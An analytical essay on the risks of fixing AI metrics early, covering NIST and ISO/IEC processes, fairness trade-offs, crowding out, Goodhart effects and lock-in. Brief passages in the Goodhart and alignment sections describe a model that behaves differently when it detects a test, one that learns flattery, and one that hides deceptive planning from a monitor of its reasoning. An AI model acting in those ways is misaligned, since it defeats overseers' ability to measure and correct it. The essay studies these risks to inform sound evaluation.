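# Standardizing AI metrics before the science is settled

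## What metric catalogues are and when the science behind them is unsettled

An AI metric is a rule that turns observations of an AI system into a number, such as the share of its answers that are wrong. Developers use metrics to decide whether one version of a system is better than another. Governments and standards bodies also publish metrics for fairness, robustness and safety, often while researchers still dispute what the numbers show. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that scores from fixed tests already shape decisions well outside research, including release criteria, marketing and procurement guidelines.

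An official list gives such scores extra weight. Critics worry that developers will optimize for whatever is on the list, and that a weak metric will stay in use long after researchers find its faults. They also worry that properties missing from the list will get less attention, including those relevant to whether an AI system does what its makers intend. Defenders reply that buyers and regulators need common metrics now, and that people improve flawed metrics by using them.

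Much of the argument concerns three organizations. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the measurement agency of the US Department of Commerce. ISO/IEC SC 42 is the joint subcommittee that writes AI standards for ISO and IEC, two international standards organizations. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy democracies, hosts an online catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI, and outsiders can submit entries to it.

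### Metrics, benchmarks and validity

Suppose a lender trains a model to flag loan applicants who are likely to default, then tests it on 1,000 past loans with known outcomes. The model gets 80 of them wrong, an error rate of 8%. Error rate is a metric, and together with the 1,000 loans it makes a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items plus a metric for scoring systems on them. A metric catalogue is a published list of metrics that a governance body issues or hosts, whether or not it endorses them. The catalogue might include an entry for error rate, with a formula and notes on use.

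Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is named for. The lender wants to know how well the model judges applicants, but it knows outcomes only for people who got a loan, and it had already turned away the applicants who looked worst. An 8% error rate on that sample is little evidence of how well the model judges the people the lender rejected. The score therefore has weak construct validity as a measure of "judging applicants", even though it was calculated correctly.

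A different problem arises if the lender starts paying its credit team according to the error rate. The team can lower the rate without improving the model by lending only to the safest applicants, whose outcomes are easy to predict. This is a Goodhart effect, the weakening of the link between a measure and its goal once people or systems optimize the measure. It can affect even a metric that was valid when it was published. Premature standardization happens earlier, when an official document fixes a metric before there is evidence that it tracks the property or outcome it stands for.

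### The ladder of official documents

How much a premature metric matters depends on the document that contains it. The table lists the kinds of document from weakest to strongest. The voting rules in the ISO and IEC rows come from ISO/IEC's 2026 procedures.

| Document | Who approves it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue entry | Whoever runs the catalogue | None |
| Voluntary guidance | An agency such as NIST | Advice that organizations can ignore |
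| Technical report (ISO/IEC) | A simple majority of the member countries voting | Information only, without requirements or even recommendations |
| Technical specification (ISO/IEC) | A two-thirds majority | May contain requirements, typically on a subject still under development |
| International standard (ISO/IEC) | A two-thirds majority, with no more than a quarter of all votes against | Requirements for anyone who chooses to follow it |
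| Harmonised standard (EU) | European standards bodies write it and the EU cites it | Voluntary, but followers get a legal presumption that they comply |
| Law | A legislature or regulator | Binding |

ISO/IEC (2021) defined a technical specification as a document that may one day become an international standard but cannot yet, for instance because consensus is in doubt or the subject is still under technical development. If a draft standard fails the final ballot, the committee can publish it as a technical specification instead. ISO describes technical specifications as being for immediate use and for collecting feedback. Rival specifications on the same subject may coexist, which suits a field with competing metrics.

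A full standard is supposed to meet a higher bar. In a note to its definition of "standard", ISO/IEC advises that standards should be based on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience". This is only advice, and national bodies decide by vote what becomes a standard. Before the vote, the committee's chair looks for consensus, which ISO/IEC defines as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. A committee can therefore reach consensus on a metric that nobody has validated. The advice also gives experience the same standing as science, so years of use in industry could support a metric that research has yet to confirm.

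Once published, these documents can last a long time. A committee must review the first edition of a report, specification or standard within five years and decide whether it is still fit for purpose. If the committee confirms the document, it can schedule the next review up to 12 years ahead, and it can do this any number of times because ISO/IEC sets no maximum lifetime. The exception is publicly available specifications, a quick format for urgent market needs. Within six years, the committee must convert such a specification into another type of document, or ISO and IEC withdraw it. This expiry rule does not apply to the documents most likely to hold a metric for decades.

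Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a high-risk AI system or general-purpose model meets a legal requirement if it conforms to a harmonised standard covering that requirement. A developer may use another method, but must then show compliance without the presumption. A metric in a harmonised standard therefore has a legal advantage over a better metric outside it. The European Commission announced the first such standard for high-risk AI in October 2026, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). That standard covers quality management, or how a company organizes its work, so no particular fairness or robustness score has this advantage yet.

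### NIST's plan and its three tiers

NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), numbered AI 100-5, sets out when a subject is ready for a standard. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had called for such a plan. NIST reissued it in April 2025, after the change of administration, with minor editorial updates only and under the names of its authors, Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025).

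NIST warns that a standard which tries to get ahead of the underlying science may prove "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". According to an appendix, companies will probably ignore such a standard if it is voluntary. If they adopt it, or a government makes them, it can hold back innovation with little or no benefit. Companies can therefore limit the harm of a bad standard by ignoring it, but this becomes harder as metrics gain legal force. Few companies will ignore a metric that brings a legal presumption, and none can lawfully ignore one in a statute.

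Standardizing too late also causes problems, which NIST describes in the same appendix. A standard is useless if the technology has already moved on, and by then incumbents may have built up infrastructure and market power that keep the standard from gaining acceptance. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, legislators wrote that late standards had helped to make compliance more burdensome than expected. They also blamed delays in setting up national authorities, so it is unclear how much of the burden came from the missing standards. As a compromise, NIST suggests publishing guidelines and technical reports first, since they take less time and prescribe less. SC 42's 2021 document on bias is a technical report.

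NIST gives its warning as a judgment, without an example of a standard that failed in this way. Evidence would be hard to find in the records of standards bodies because, as NIST concedes, most of them do not track what their standards achieve, and download or sales figures are poor substitutes. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, likewise found no formal or shared method for measuring how standards development affects innovation and trust. The benefits of early standards are therefore as undocumented as the harms.

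To rank topics, NIST applied four criteria:

- Experts and stakeholders have identified a well-defined, widely recognized need for an international standard.
- Global involvement can substantially improve the standard's speed, quality, relevance or adoption.
- Timely delivery would make the standard much more useful, for example because other standards depend on it.
- The scientific groundwork exists, or researchers can extend it far enough to support a technically robust standard.

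Only the last of NIST's four criteria is about the science, and it is lenient because groundwork that researchers could still do also counts. The other three concern demand and timing. NIST applied all four qualitatively, without scores or weights, and sorted the topics into three tiers.

The top tier holds topics that NIST considers urgent and ready to standardize: terminology, measurement methods and metrics, the labeling of AI-generated content, risk management, security and privacy, transparency between companies, training-data practices, and incident response. The middle tier holds topics that need more scientific work or depend on other standards being written first: energy use, procedures for certifying compliance, and test datasets. The bottom tier holds topics that need significant foundational research, such as explainability, the design of human-AI teams, and the measurement of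 AI hardware.

A topic needs only one mature sub-topic to enter the top tier, so the tier labels don't show how much readiness varies within a topic. The clearest case is "Measurement methods and metrics." NIST considers bias testing ripe for standardization, along with general methods such as ways of demonstrating construct validity. But it says more work may be needed first on red-teaming (in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave), tests of effects on people in realistic settings, and the question of which tests work best for safety risks. NIST wants accelerated study of all of these. Someone who read only the executive summary could easily think that safety tests were ready.

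Explainability techniques, which give information about how a system reached its output, are in the bottom tier because of a validity problem. Researchers have proposed many of them, but NIST writes that they have not established how useful each one is and for what purpose. This suggests that the number of available methods is a poor guide to readiness.

NIST puts metrics in the top tier but test datasets in the middle one, because people must agree on what to test, and how, before they can settle on the data. A benchmark needs both a metric and a fixed set of items, so by NIST's reasoning an official benchmark should come later than an official metric.

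### Signs of unsettled science

NIST acknowledges that the field needs a more rigorous way to judge whether a topic is ready to standardize. For now, rough signs that a topic is not ready include accepted metrics that conflict with one another, scores that fail to predict outcomes, and disputes among experts about the concept being measured.

Fairness is the best-understood case of conflict, because the conflict is a matter of algebra. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that she had derived while studying scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend. It applies equally to the loan model. Take one group of applicants and define four proportions:

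- $p$, the base rate, is the share of the group who would default.
- $TPR$, the true positive rate, is the share of those defaulters whom the model flags.
- $PPV$, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged applicants who would in fact default.
- $FPR$, the false positive rate, is the share of people who would repay but whom the model flags anyway.

In a group of $N$ people there are $pN$ defaulters, and the model correctly flags $TPR \times pN$ of them. For every correct flag there are $(1-PPV)/PPV$ wrong ones, by the definition of $PPV$. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the $(1-p)N$ people who would repay gives

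$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times TPR$$

Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants have base rates of 50% and 20%, and the model is equally good in both by two common measures, with $PPV$ and $TPR$ both 0.8.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

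The lender can truthfully say that a flag means the same thing in both groups, while an applicant can truthfully say that a reliable payer in group A is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B. A third metric, the share of each group that the model flags, is 50% for group A and 20% for group B.

The lender cannot remove the conflict by tuning the model. To lower group A's false positive rate to 5% while keeping $PPV$ at 0.8, it would have to let $TPR$ fall to 0.2, catching only 100 of the 500 defaulters. If it held $TPR$ at 0.8 instead, $PPV$ in group A would rise to about 0.94, and a flag would no longer indicate the same risk of default in both groups. Leaving aside degenerate cases, all three measures can match across groups only if the base rates are equal or the model never flags anyone wrongly.

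This mathematics is settled, but people disagree about which error matters more, and the answer may differ between lending, hiring and bail. That narrows what NIST's "ready" label for bias testing can mean. A standard could tell developers how to calculate and report each metric. But a standard that chose one metric or set a pass mark would be settling a moral and legal question as if it were a technical one. When base rates differ, no realistic model could meet a standard that required equality on all three.

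The link between scores and outcomes is harder to judge. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's immediate output from what follows when people use it. An evaluator can use a benchmark to find out how often a system gives the most accurate answer, but has to study people's work to find out whether AI assistants improve its quality. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of AI-written code that runs correctly but that users often misunderstand and misapply. A test of whether the code runs would not detect this problem. Scores can also be inflated when test items leak into the training data or developers tune a model to the test.

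It is less clear how common such gaps are. Weidinger and colleagues cite a review which found that, as of December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system. The figure is old for this field, and it shows only that evaluators seldom looked beyond the output, not that scores and outcomes diverge. Many metrics are best described as unchecked, and the definition of premature standardization covers unchecked metrics.

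Researchers also disagree about the concepts that metrics are meant to measure. Weidinger and colleagues, for example, break "misinformation" into at least three parts: whether a statement is false, whether people are likely to believe it, and how it spreads. An evaluator can check the first from the model's output, but the second requires experiments with people, and the third requires research on the wider systems through which the statement travels. The name "misinformation rate" would be too broad for a catalogue entry that covered only false statements.

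But dispute alone is a poor reason to stop measuring. Early thermometers disagreed, which led their makers to look for a more reliable liquid, and later attempts at calibration led to a better understanding of temperature. Weidinger and colleagues use this history to argue for refining AI metrics step by step. Their argument is a good one for measuring early and comparing results, but it gives less support to writing a single metric into a document that committees may leave unchanged for 12 years at a time.

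### Alignment-relevant properties and crowding out

An alignment-relevant property is one that bears on whether an AI system pursues intended goals and accepts correction. The loan model hardly raises the issue. An AI agent that can run code and send messages does, and for such a system the main properties are:

- honesty, including about its own actions and mistakes
- staying within the tasks that people have authorized
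- accepting correction, including interruption or shutdown
- behaving the same way whether or not it appears to be under test

These properties are hard to measure. Researchers can count false statements, but to call a statement dishonest they also need an account of what the system had reason to think was true. The last property undermines tests of the others, because if a system can recognize a test, its good score may not carry over to ordinary use. In NIST's scheme, the sub-topics closest to such tests are red-teaming and tests for safety risks, which NIST marked for further study. A standards body that followed NIST's order of readiness would reach bias metrics well before these tests.

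That order could lead to crowding out, in which rewards for a measured property reduce effort on an unmeasured one. For example, a developer might have two engineers working on honesty tests. A regulator then publishes a bias metric and rewards good scores, and the developer moves one of the engineers to bias work. If the reward caused the move, this is crowding out. If the developer never had anyone working on honesty, that is neglect, which the metric did not cause. The developer might also respond to the reward by hiring a third engineer for bias work, which would not reduce the effort on honesty.

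If a survey shows that developers report many bias scores and few honesty scores, the metric may have crowded out work on honesty, or developers may have neglected honesty anyway. To tell which, a researcher has to know how much effort went into honesty before the metric was introduced, or find similar developers who were never subject to it.

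## What economic theory predicts about measured and unmeasured properties

In economic theory, whether a bias metric draws engineers away from honesty work depends on how doing one kind of work affects the effort the other requires. The standard treatment, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), models an agent with several tasks and an employer who can measure only some of them. Its main example is a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. In the model, teachers may work harder, as supporters expected, or neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favor of the basic skills that standardized exams test, as opponents expected.

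### One lab, two properties

Suppose an AI lab chooses how much effort $m$ to put into a measured property, such as bias, and how much effort $u$ to put into an unmeasured one, such as honesty. Each unit of effort brings the lab a private benefit of 1, perhaps because customers notice or because staff care. A regulator adds a reward $r$ for each unit of $m$. The lab's payoff is

$$(1+r)m + u - \tfrac{1}{2}(m^2+u^2) - \gamma mu$$

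The squared terms make each extra unit of effort harder than the last. The interaction between the tasks is $\gamma$, which lies between −1 and 1. Work on one task makes work on the other harder when $\gamma$ is positive and easier when it is negative.

The lab adds effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. The next unit of $m$ costs $m + \gamma u$ and brings in $1 + r$, while the next unit of $u$ costs $u + \gamma m$ and brings in 1. So

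$$m + \gamma u = 1 + r \qquad\text{and}\qquad u + \gamma m = 1$$

The second equation gives $u = 1 - \gamma m$. Putting that into the first and solving,

$$m = \frac{1+r-\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad u = \frac{1-\gamma(1+r)}{1-\gamma^2}$$

as long as $u$ does not come out negative, in which case the lab sets it to zero.

| Interaction $\gamma$ | Reward $r$ | Measured effort $m$ | Unmeasured effort $u$ |
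|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

With $\gamma = 0.5$, the reward leads the lab to stop all honesty work. Once $m$ reaches 2, even the first unit of $u$ costs 1, as much as the lab would gain from it. Total effort still rises from 1.33 to 2, so a regulator who tracked only the lab's overall spending on safety would see growth. With $\gamma = -0.5$, the same reward raises honesty work by a third. The case $\gamma = 0$ corresponds to the developer that hires another engineer for bias work and leaves the honesty team unchanged.

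In a real lab, anything fixed in the short run raises $\gamma$, such as the number of engineers, the computing time set aside for tests, or the release date. A technical conflict would also raise it, for instance if training a model to avoid biased statements also taught it to evade questions it could answer truthfully. Shared tools lower $\gamma$. Software that logs everything an AI agent does could serve a bias audit and also help researchers check whether the agent stays within its authorized tasks. Since a lab can hire people and buy computing time, $\gamma$ probably falls over the years, so a study that ran for a few months could find more crowding out than a longer one.

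The private benefit from $u$ matters too, because the reward can crowd out only effort that the lab would have made voluntarily. If the lab gained nothing from honesty and $\gamma$ were 0.5, it would choose $u = 0$ with or without the reward, which is neglect rather than crowding out. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly assumed that teachers would teach some higher-level thinking without being paid extra for it.

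### How strongly to reward a metric

The same model shows when a regulator should hold back. Let $b_m$ and $b_u$ be what one more unit of each kind of effort is worth to the public, beyond the lab's own gain. In this notation, the best reward in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is

$$r^* = \frac{b_m - \gamma b_u}{1 + \rho\sigma^2(1-\gamma^2)}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the random error in the measurement and $\rho$ is the lab's aversion to risk. The formula applies while $u$ is above zero. A noisier metric deserves a weaker reward. More important is the numerator: with $\gamma = 0.5$, the best reward is zero if honesty is worth twice as much as the measured property, and below zero if it is worth more than that. A regulator who cannot measure honesty can encourage it only by rewarding its competitor less.

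At $\gamma = 1$ the cost depends only on total effort, $m + u$. Without a reward, the lab does one unit of work and doesn't care how that work is split between $m$ and $u$, so it would follow a regulator's advice. Even a tiny reward for $m$ moves all the work to $m$. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this case to explain why home remodeling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. They proved that a fixed wage is best, even for a contractor who is indifferent to risk, if unmeasured care is essential to the job. For AI metrics, this favors guidance without rewards when the unmeasured property is vital and competes directly with the measured one for effort.

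The construction example also supports standardization. Commercial building contracts often do include bonuses or penalties for timing. Holmstrom and Milgrom attributed this to the greater standardization of commercial construction, which lets buyers specify and monitor quality as well. By this reasoning, adding metrics may correct a lopsided list if the new ones are valid, whereas a bad honesty metric would only shift the distortion.

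Their other remedy is to split up the jobs. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong rewards, and the rest to another worker without such rewards. A lab could likewise fund its honesty team from a budget that does not depend on official scores. But some tasks are hard to separate. For example, a factory worker on piece rates can always trade quality for speed. Similarly, training an AI model can change many of its properties at once, so separate teams would not fully protect its honesty from efforts to raise another score.

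The theory cannot determine the value of $\gamma$ for any real lab. Holmstrom and Milgrom cited evidence that electronics firms tend to use their own sales staff, rather than independent representatives, where individual sales are hard to measure. This fits the model, but it only shows which contracts firms choose. Later economists ran field experiments to test whether effort moves when rewards change.

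### Four ways a score and a goal come apart

The discussion so far has assumed that the regulator rewards effort on the measured property itself, with some random error. In practice the regulator rewards a score, which can lead to Goodhart effects. These are named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described the problem in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. It calls the party that uses the metric the regulator, though this could also be a lab judging its own models.

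Regressional Goodhart is the mildest variant. Any imperfect score is partly noise, so selecting the highest scorers also selects for luck. Suppose that models' true accuracy on questions about their own past actions averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that a short test adds random error of the same size. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate for a model that scores 78% is 74%, because on average half of its 8-point lead over the mean is luck. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric. It does little harm in itself, because a higher score is still a sign of a better model and a statistician can correct for the noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, describes it as seemingly the easiest variant to beat.

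In extremal Goodhart, selecting heavily on a score pushes systems outside the range where people had seen it track the goal. This could happen when user ratings serve as a metric for helpfulness. Among ordinary answers, the highly rated ones may well be more helpful. Flattery might also raise ratings without anyone noticing, because ordinary answers contain so little of it. A developer who trained hard on ratings could then end up with a model that flatters constantly, and an analyst who had studied only ordinary answers would have had no warning. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behavior can change sharply as optimization increases.

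Causal Goodhart arises when the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the metric and the goal. Some AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a lab might count how often this text mentions deceiving the user. As long as nobody trains on the count, it could be a useful sign of deceptive planning. If the lab penalizes such mentions in training, the model may learn to leave them out while still planning to deceive. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this kind of intervention to a teacher changing students' grades, which alters the metric without adding learning.

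Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with goals of its own. The usual example is from colonial India, where British authorities supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The equivalent for a public benchmark is a developer who trains a model on the test questions. Holmstrom and Milgrom described a documented case from 1989, in which a South Carolina teacher was caught giving students answers to statewide tests to improve her own performance rating.

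Official metrics introduce adversarial effects because one party sets the metric and another is scored on it. A lab that suppresses mentions of deception because it misunderstands its own metric is a case of causal Goodhart, but if it does so to satisfy a government, the case is adversarial and the lab has less reason to look for the mistake. An AI system that recognizes when it is being tested could be another source of adversarial effects. Different Goodhart effects also need different remedies, since a longer test reduces noise but doesn't stop anyone from training on the answers.

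El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of gaps between metric and goal, meaning how common very large gaps are. Harm is more likely when the tail is long. This is a problem for a standards body because a validation study on typical systems reveals the typical gap, while the danger depends on rare, extreme ones.

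Omitted properties can also suffer when the optimizer is the AI system itself. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell of an AI whose goal leaves out some of the things people care about. When the AI uses resources optimally for that goal, the result for the omitted things can be catastrophic. This result assumes full optimization, and a lab responding to a modest regulatory reward may optimize much less.

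### Why users keep an inferior metric

A metric's faults matter more if people keep using it after researchers find them. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) explains why they might. Some products are worth more to each user when more people use compatible ones. If users of such a product can only switch gradually, the first to switch bear most of the temporary disadvantage of being incompatible. Users may therefore stay with a standard even when they would all be better off leaving it, which economists call excess inertia.

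Suppose ten labs report the same robustness metric, and each gains 1 from every other lab whose scores it can compare with its own. A new metric is worth an extra 4 to each lab that uses it. If all ten switched, each would be 4 better off. But a lab that switched alone would gain 4 and lose nine comparisons, a net loss of 5. The second lab to switch would lose 3, the third would lose 1, and only the fourth would gain immediately. No lab will switch unless the first three expect the others to follow soon. If the old metric also brought each lab a legal presumption of compliance worth 3, a lab would gain immediately only after five others had switched, although a complete switch would still leave all ten better off.

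Farrell and Saloner also describe the opposite error, excess momentum, in which newcomers adopt a new standard and may ignore the loss to users of the old one. A lab with years of past scores, for example, could lose the ability to compare them with anyone else's results. Keeping an old metric is therefore not always a mistake.

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, told the best-known history of this kind. In the late 1860s and early 1870s the printer Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter to keep the metal typebars from jamming. By the early 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 machines with his layout in the United States, and rival designs soon avoided the jams altogether. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY. David identified three conditions that locked it in:

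- Technical interrelatedness: a keyboard is useful only with typists who know it, and touch typing had developed on QWERTY.
- Economies of scale: each new QWERTY typist or machine made the system cheaper for the next user.
- Quasi-irreversible investment: manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn one.

David compared the process to drawing balls from an urn and returning each with another of the same color. If the leading color's advantage grows without limit, one color eventually takes over almost completely, but which one depends on chance in the early draws. David judged that competition drove the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

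AI metrics can meet all three conditions. Test software and auditors' training have to fit the metric, each additional score makes the others more informative, and a lab cannot easily recreate old results under a new rule once it has retired the old models. David's history also suggests that a metric may become locked in even if standards bodies and governments wait. No committee or government imposed QWERTY on the typewriter makers, and AI developers may likewise lock in a metric by themselves, perhaps the one that an early market leader happened to use.

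Other economists reject David's reading. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, found that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient adaptations to the needs and technical problems of their time. Spulber, in *Unlocking Technology*, argues that consumers can escape lock-in by coordinating their choices. David conceded in a reply to critics that it is hard to judge how much such histories matter economically, because one has to specify what would have happened otherwise. Railway gauges may be a better example of lock-in. According to *Path Dependence*, an article for economic historians, new lines nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they joined, even when engineers favored another.

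Metrics are also easier to change than keyboards or railways in one respect. A lab that keeps its models' raw answers can often calculate an old metric and a new one from the same data, and publish both while others switch to the new one. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists four routes to compatibility: market adoption, committee negotiation, following a leader, and using converters or supporting two standards at once, as such a lab does. Lock-in should therefore be weak for a formula applied to stored data, stronger for a benchmark that needs fresh human testing, and strongest for a metric in a document that only a vote can change.

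### What early agreement gains

Despite these risks, having any common metric has benefits. If three developers test honesty in three ways, a hospital choosing among them learns little from their scores. According to *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025), standards reduce this sort of uncertainty and the cost of doing business. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) adds that one company often supplies the data for an AI system, another trains the underlying model, and a third adapts or deploys it. Standards can settle who is responsible for what and help each firm check the others' work. A shared metric can also focus research, as word error rate did for speech recognition.

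Small firms have the most to gain from shared infrastructure. If a sound test costs \$500,000 to develop, fifty firms that share one would pay \$10,000 each instead of \$500,000. But the saving depends on what the standard requires. A mandatory \$100,000 audit would take a tenth of the revenue of a firm with \$1 million in sales, but a negligible share of a very large firm's. Mueller and Yoo warn that a large firm may try to shape a standard to raise its smaller rivals' costs. Berg, an economist at the University of Florida, noted that standardization can help some firms enter a market while keeping attractive technologies out, and that it is hard to tell in advance which standards will do more good than harm.

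Mueller and Yoo also object to judging standards against an unachievable ideal. They compare private standards with government regulation, but the point applies to metrics too. The realistic alternative to a flawed common metric is often a set of private metrics, with each developer choosing one that makes its own systems look good.

### When waiting costs more than being wrong

Taking as the ideal a sound common metric from today, the two courses can be compared by how far each falls short of it. Let

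- $c$ be the yearly cost of having no common metric,
- $T$ the number of years before research shows which metric is sound,
- $p$ the chance that a metric chosen today is the wrong one,
- $h$ the yearly harm from using a wrong metric,
- $L$ the number of years that a wrong metric survives after the research is in, and
- $s$ the one-off cost of replacing it.

Waiting then costs more than choosing now if

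$$cT > p\,[h(T+L) + s]$$

Suppose $c$ and $h$ are both \$2 million a year, $T$ is three years, $p$ is 40% and $s$ is \$1 million. Waiting costs \$6 million. If an ISO/IEC committee replaced the wrong metric at its first five-year review, $L$ would be two years, and the expected cost of choosing early would be \$4.4 million. If the committee instead confirmed the metric and next reviewed it 12 years later, $L$ would be 14 years and the expected cost would be \$14 million. Choosing early and waiting have the same expected cost when $L$ is four years. With these numbers, how soon users can replace a bad metric matters more than whether they choose early or late.

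Under the inequality, agreeing early is better when incompatible results do a lot of damage, research is slow, the candidate metrics are about equally good and replacement is quick. Waiting is better when a wrong metric does serious harm. For an alignment-relevant property, that harm might be false confidence that a dangerous system is safe. Mueller and Yoo observe that precise specifications give clearer guidance but go out of date sooner. In *The Real Options Approach to Standardization*, Gaynor and Bradner (2001) argue for standards made of modules that users can replace one at a time, which would reduce both $L$ and $s$.

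Two assumptions in the inequality make waiting look better than it is. The first is that knowledge arrives whether or not anyone uses the metrics. Choi (1994), in *Standardization and Experimentation*, assumed instead that users learn what a technology is worth only by using it, so delay is useful when different users try different options in the meantime. The second is that everyone will agree once they have the evidence. In Choi's model, two users try two rival technologies for a period and then decide whether to converge, but by then each has invested in its own and may be reluctant to switch.

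Suppose two labs have tried different metrics, and one metric turns out to be worth 1 more than the other. Using the same metric is worth 2 to each lab, and switching costs 4. The lab with the worse metric would gain only 3 by switching, so it does not switch. But its switch would also give the other lab 2, so together they would gain 5, more than the cost. Choi showed that users who foresee such failures agree on a standard at the outset more often than is best for them jointly. A government or large buyer that could reliably bring developers onto one metric later would make it safer to experiment first.

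Formal committees may not be very reliable. *Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization* (Farrell, 1996) shows that negotiations in which each side holds out for the other to concede can be excessively slow. Early talks have an advantage because companies have not yet built their testing around rival metrics. Users in Choi's model start with no stake in either technology, but AI developers usually know which metrics make their current systems look good, so even early talks would be harder than in that model.

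### How to tell the outcomes apart

These theories predict effects that researchers can look for. The table includes the possibility that publishing a metric changes nothing, which one would expect if the metric is listed in a catalogue but no buyer or regulator rewards good scores on it.

| Outcome | Expected observations | What could look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | After the reward begins, effort on the unmeasured property falls compared with similar developers who have no reward, and it falls most where staff and computing budgets are fixed | Neglect that predates the metric |
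| Lock-in | Developers keep a metric after a better one is available, newcomers adopt it too, and users switch together once a large buyer or regulator moves | A metric that lasts because it still works |
| Harmless listing | Effort and the choice of metrics follow the same trend after publication as before | A real effect that is too small or slow for the study to detect |

Counting published scores is an unreliable way to detect crowding out, because a lab may do honesty research that it never publishes, or keep publishing results from an old test after the team behind it has left. The metric has helped if effort on the unmeasured property rises with the reward, as it does when $\gamma = -0.5$.

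To identify lock-in, a researcher needs to know when a better metric became available. Without that date, the researcher cannot tell whether a long-lived metric is good or bad, and much of the disagreement between David and Kay is about this distinction. Identifying a Goodhart effect requires different evidence, namely that the official score improves while an independent measure of the same property, which nobody has been rewarded for improving, stays flat or gets worse.

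## NIST's record with software, password and translation metrics

NIST has set standards for computing since the 1960s, so some of its early choices are old enough to judge by their results. Its federal software standards, its estimate of password strength and its use of the BLEU score for machine translation all ran into trouble. Word error rate, the measure it used for speech recognition, worked well despite obvious flaws. (Until 1988 the agency's name was the National Bureau of Standards.)

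### Federal software standards

In the Brooks Act of 1965, Congress told NIST to develop uniform standards for the federal government's computers. NIST called them Federal Information Processing Standards, or FIPS, and issued more than 120 by 1986. The law professor Bryan Choi, in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, tells their history. (The economist Choi, who modeled experimentation with rival technologies, is a different person.)

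Many early FIPS covered simple matters such as magnetic tape and county codes. Standardizing programming languages was a bigger job, though NIST understood the problem well when it started. Each computer maker supplied its own compiler, the tool that turns a program into machine instructions, and the same COBOL program could behave differently with different makers' compilers. NIST had helped develop COBOL since 1959, and industry had agreed on a standard version in 1968. In 1972 NIST made that version the first federal standard language, then tested whether vendors' compilers followed it. The effort worked, and within a few years more than 61% of domestic federal installations used COBOL.

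In 1980 NIST told agencies to use only approved programming languages, which then meant COBOL, FORTRAN and BASIC. It expected the government's buying power to lead the rest of the industry to adopt them too. But a new standard took NIST about three years to write alone, or five with an industry group, and commercial developers moved to languages such as C without waiting. NIST approved C only in 1991, almost two decades after its invention. Agencies found that the rules hindered them more than they helped, and often ignored them. NIST dropped the language restriction by the mid-1980s. It had also required agencies to get written approval from the Secretary of Commerce before they deviated from a standard, but by 1991 it let agency heads decide without a written request.

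The Department of Defense had a similar experience, even though it had more power to enforce its choice. It made its own programming language, Ada, mandatory in 1987 and dropped the requirement in 1997. By then Ada accounted for about 2% of the software market, and many military projects had used other languages without the required waiver.

In this case, the technology moved faster than the standards. Unsettled science had little to do with it, because a compiler either follows a language standard or doesn't. NIST's attempt to standardize software development is closer to the problem with AI metrics. In 1976 NIST published detailed instructions for documenting a program at every stage of its development, and in 1983 it recommended that developers plan all their testing at the outset. According to Choi, NIST had no agreed practices or objective measures to base this advice on.

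Developers largely disregarded the 1976 instructions. At a workshop six years later, NIST admitted that many software users did not know of them. Attendees more commonly thought that documentation was poorly suited to standardization and that following the instructions had not produced useful results. Projects that planned everything first tended to run late, go over budget and deliver features that did not meet users' needs. By 1987 NIST had stopped specifying minimum testing tasks for noncritical software.

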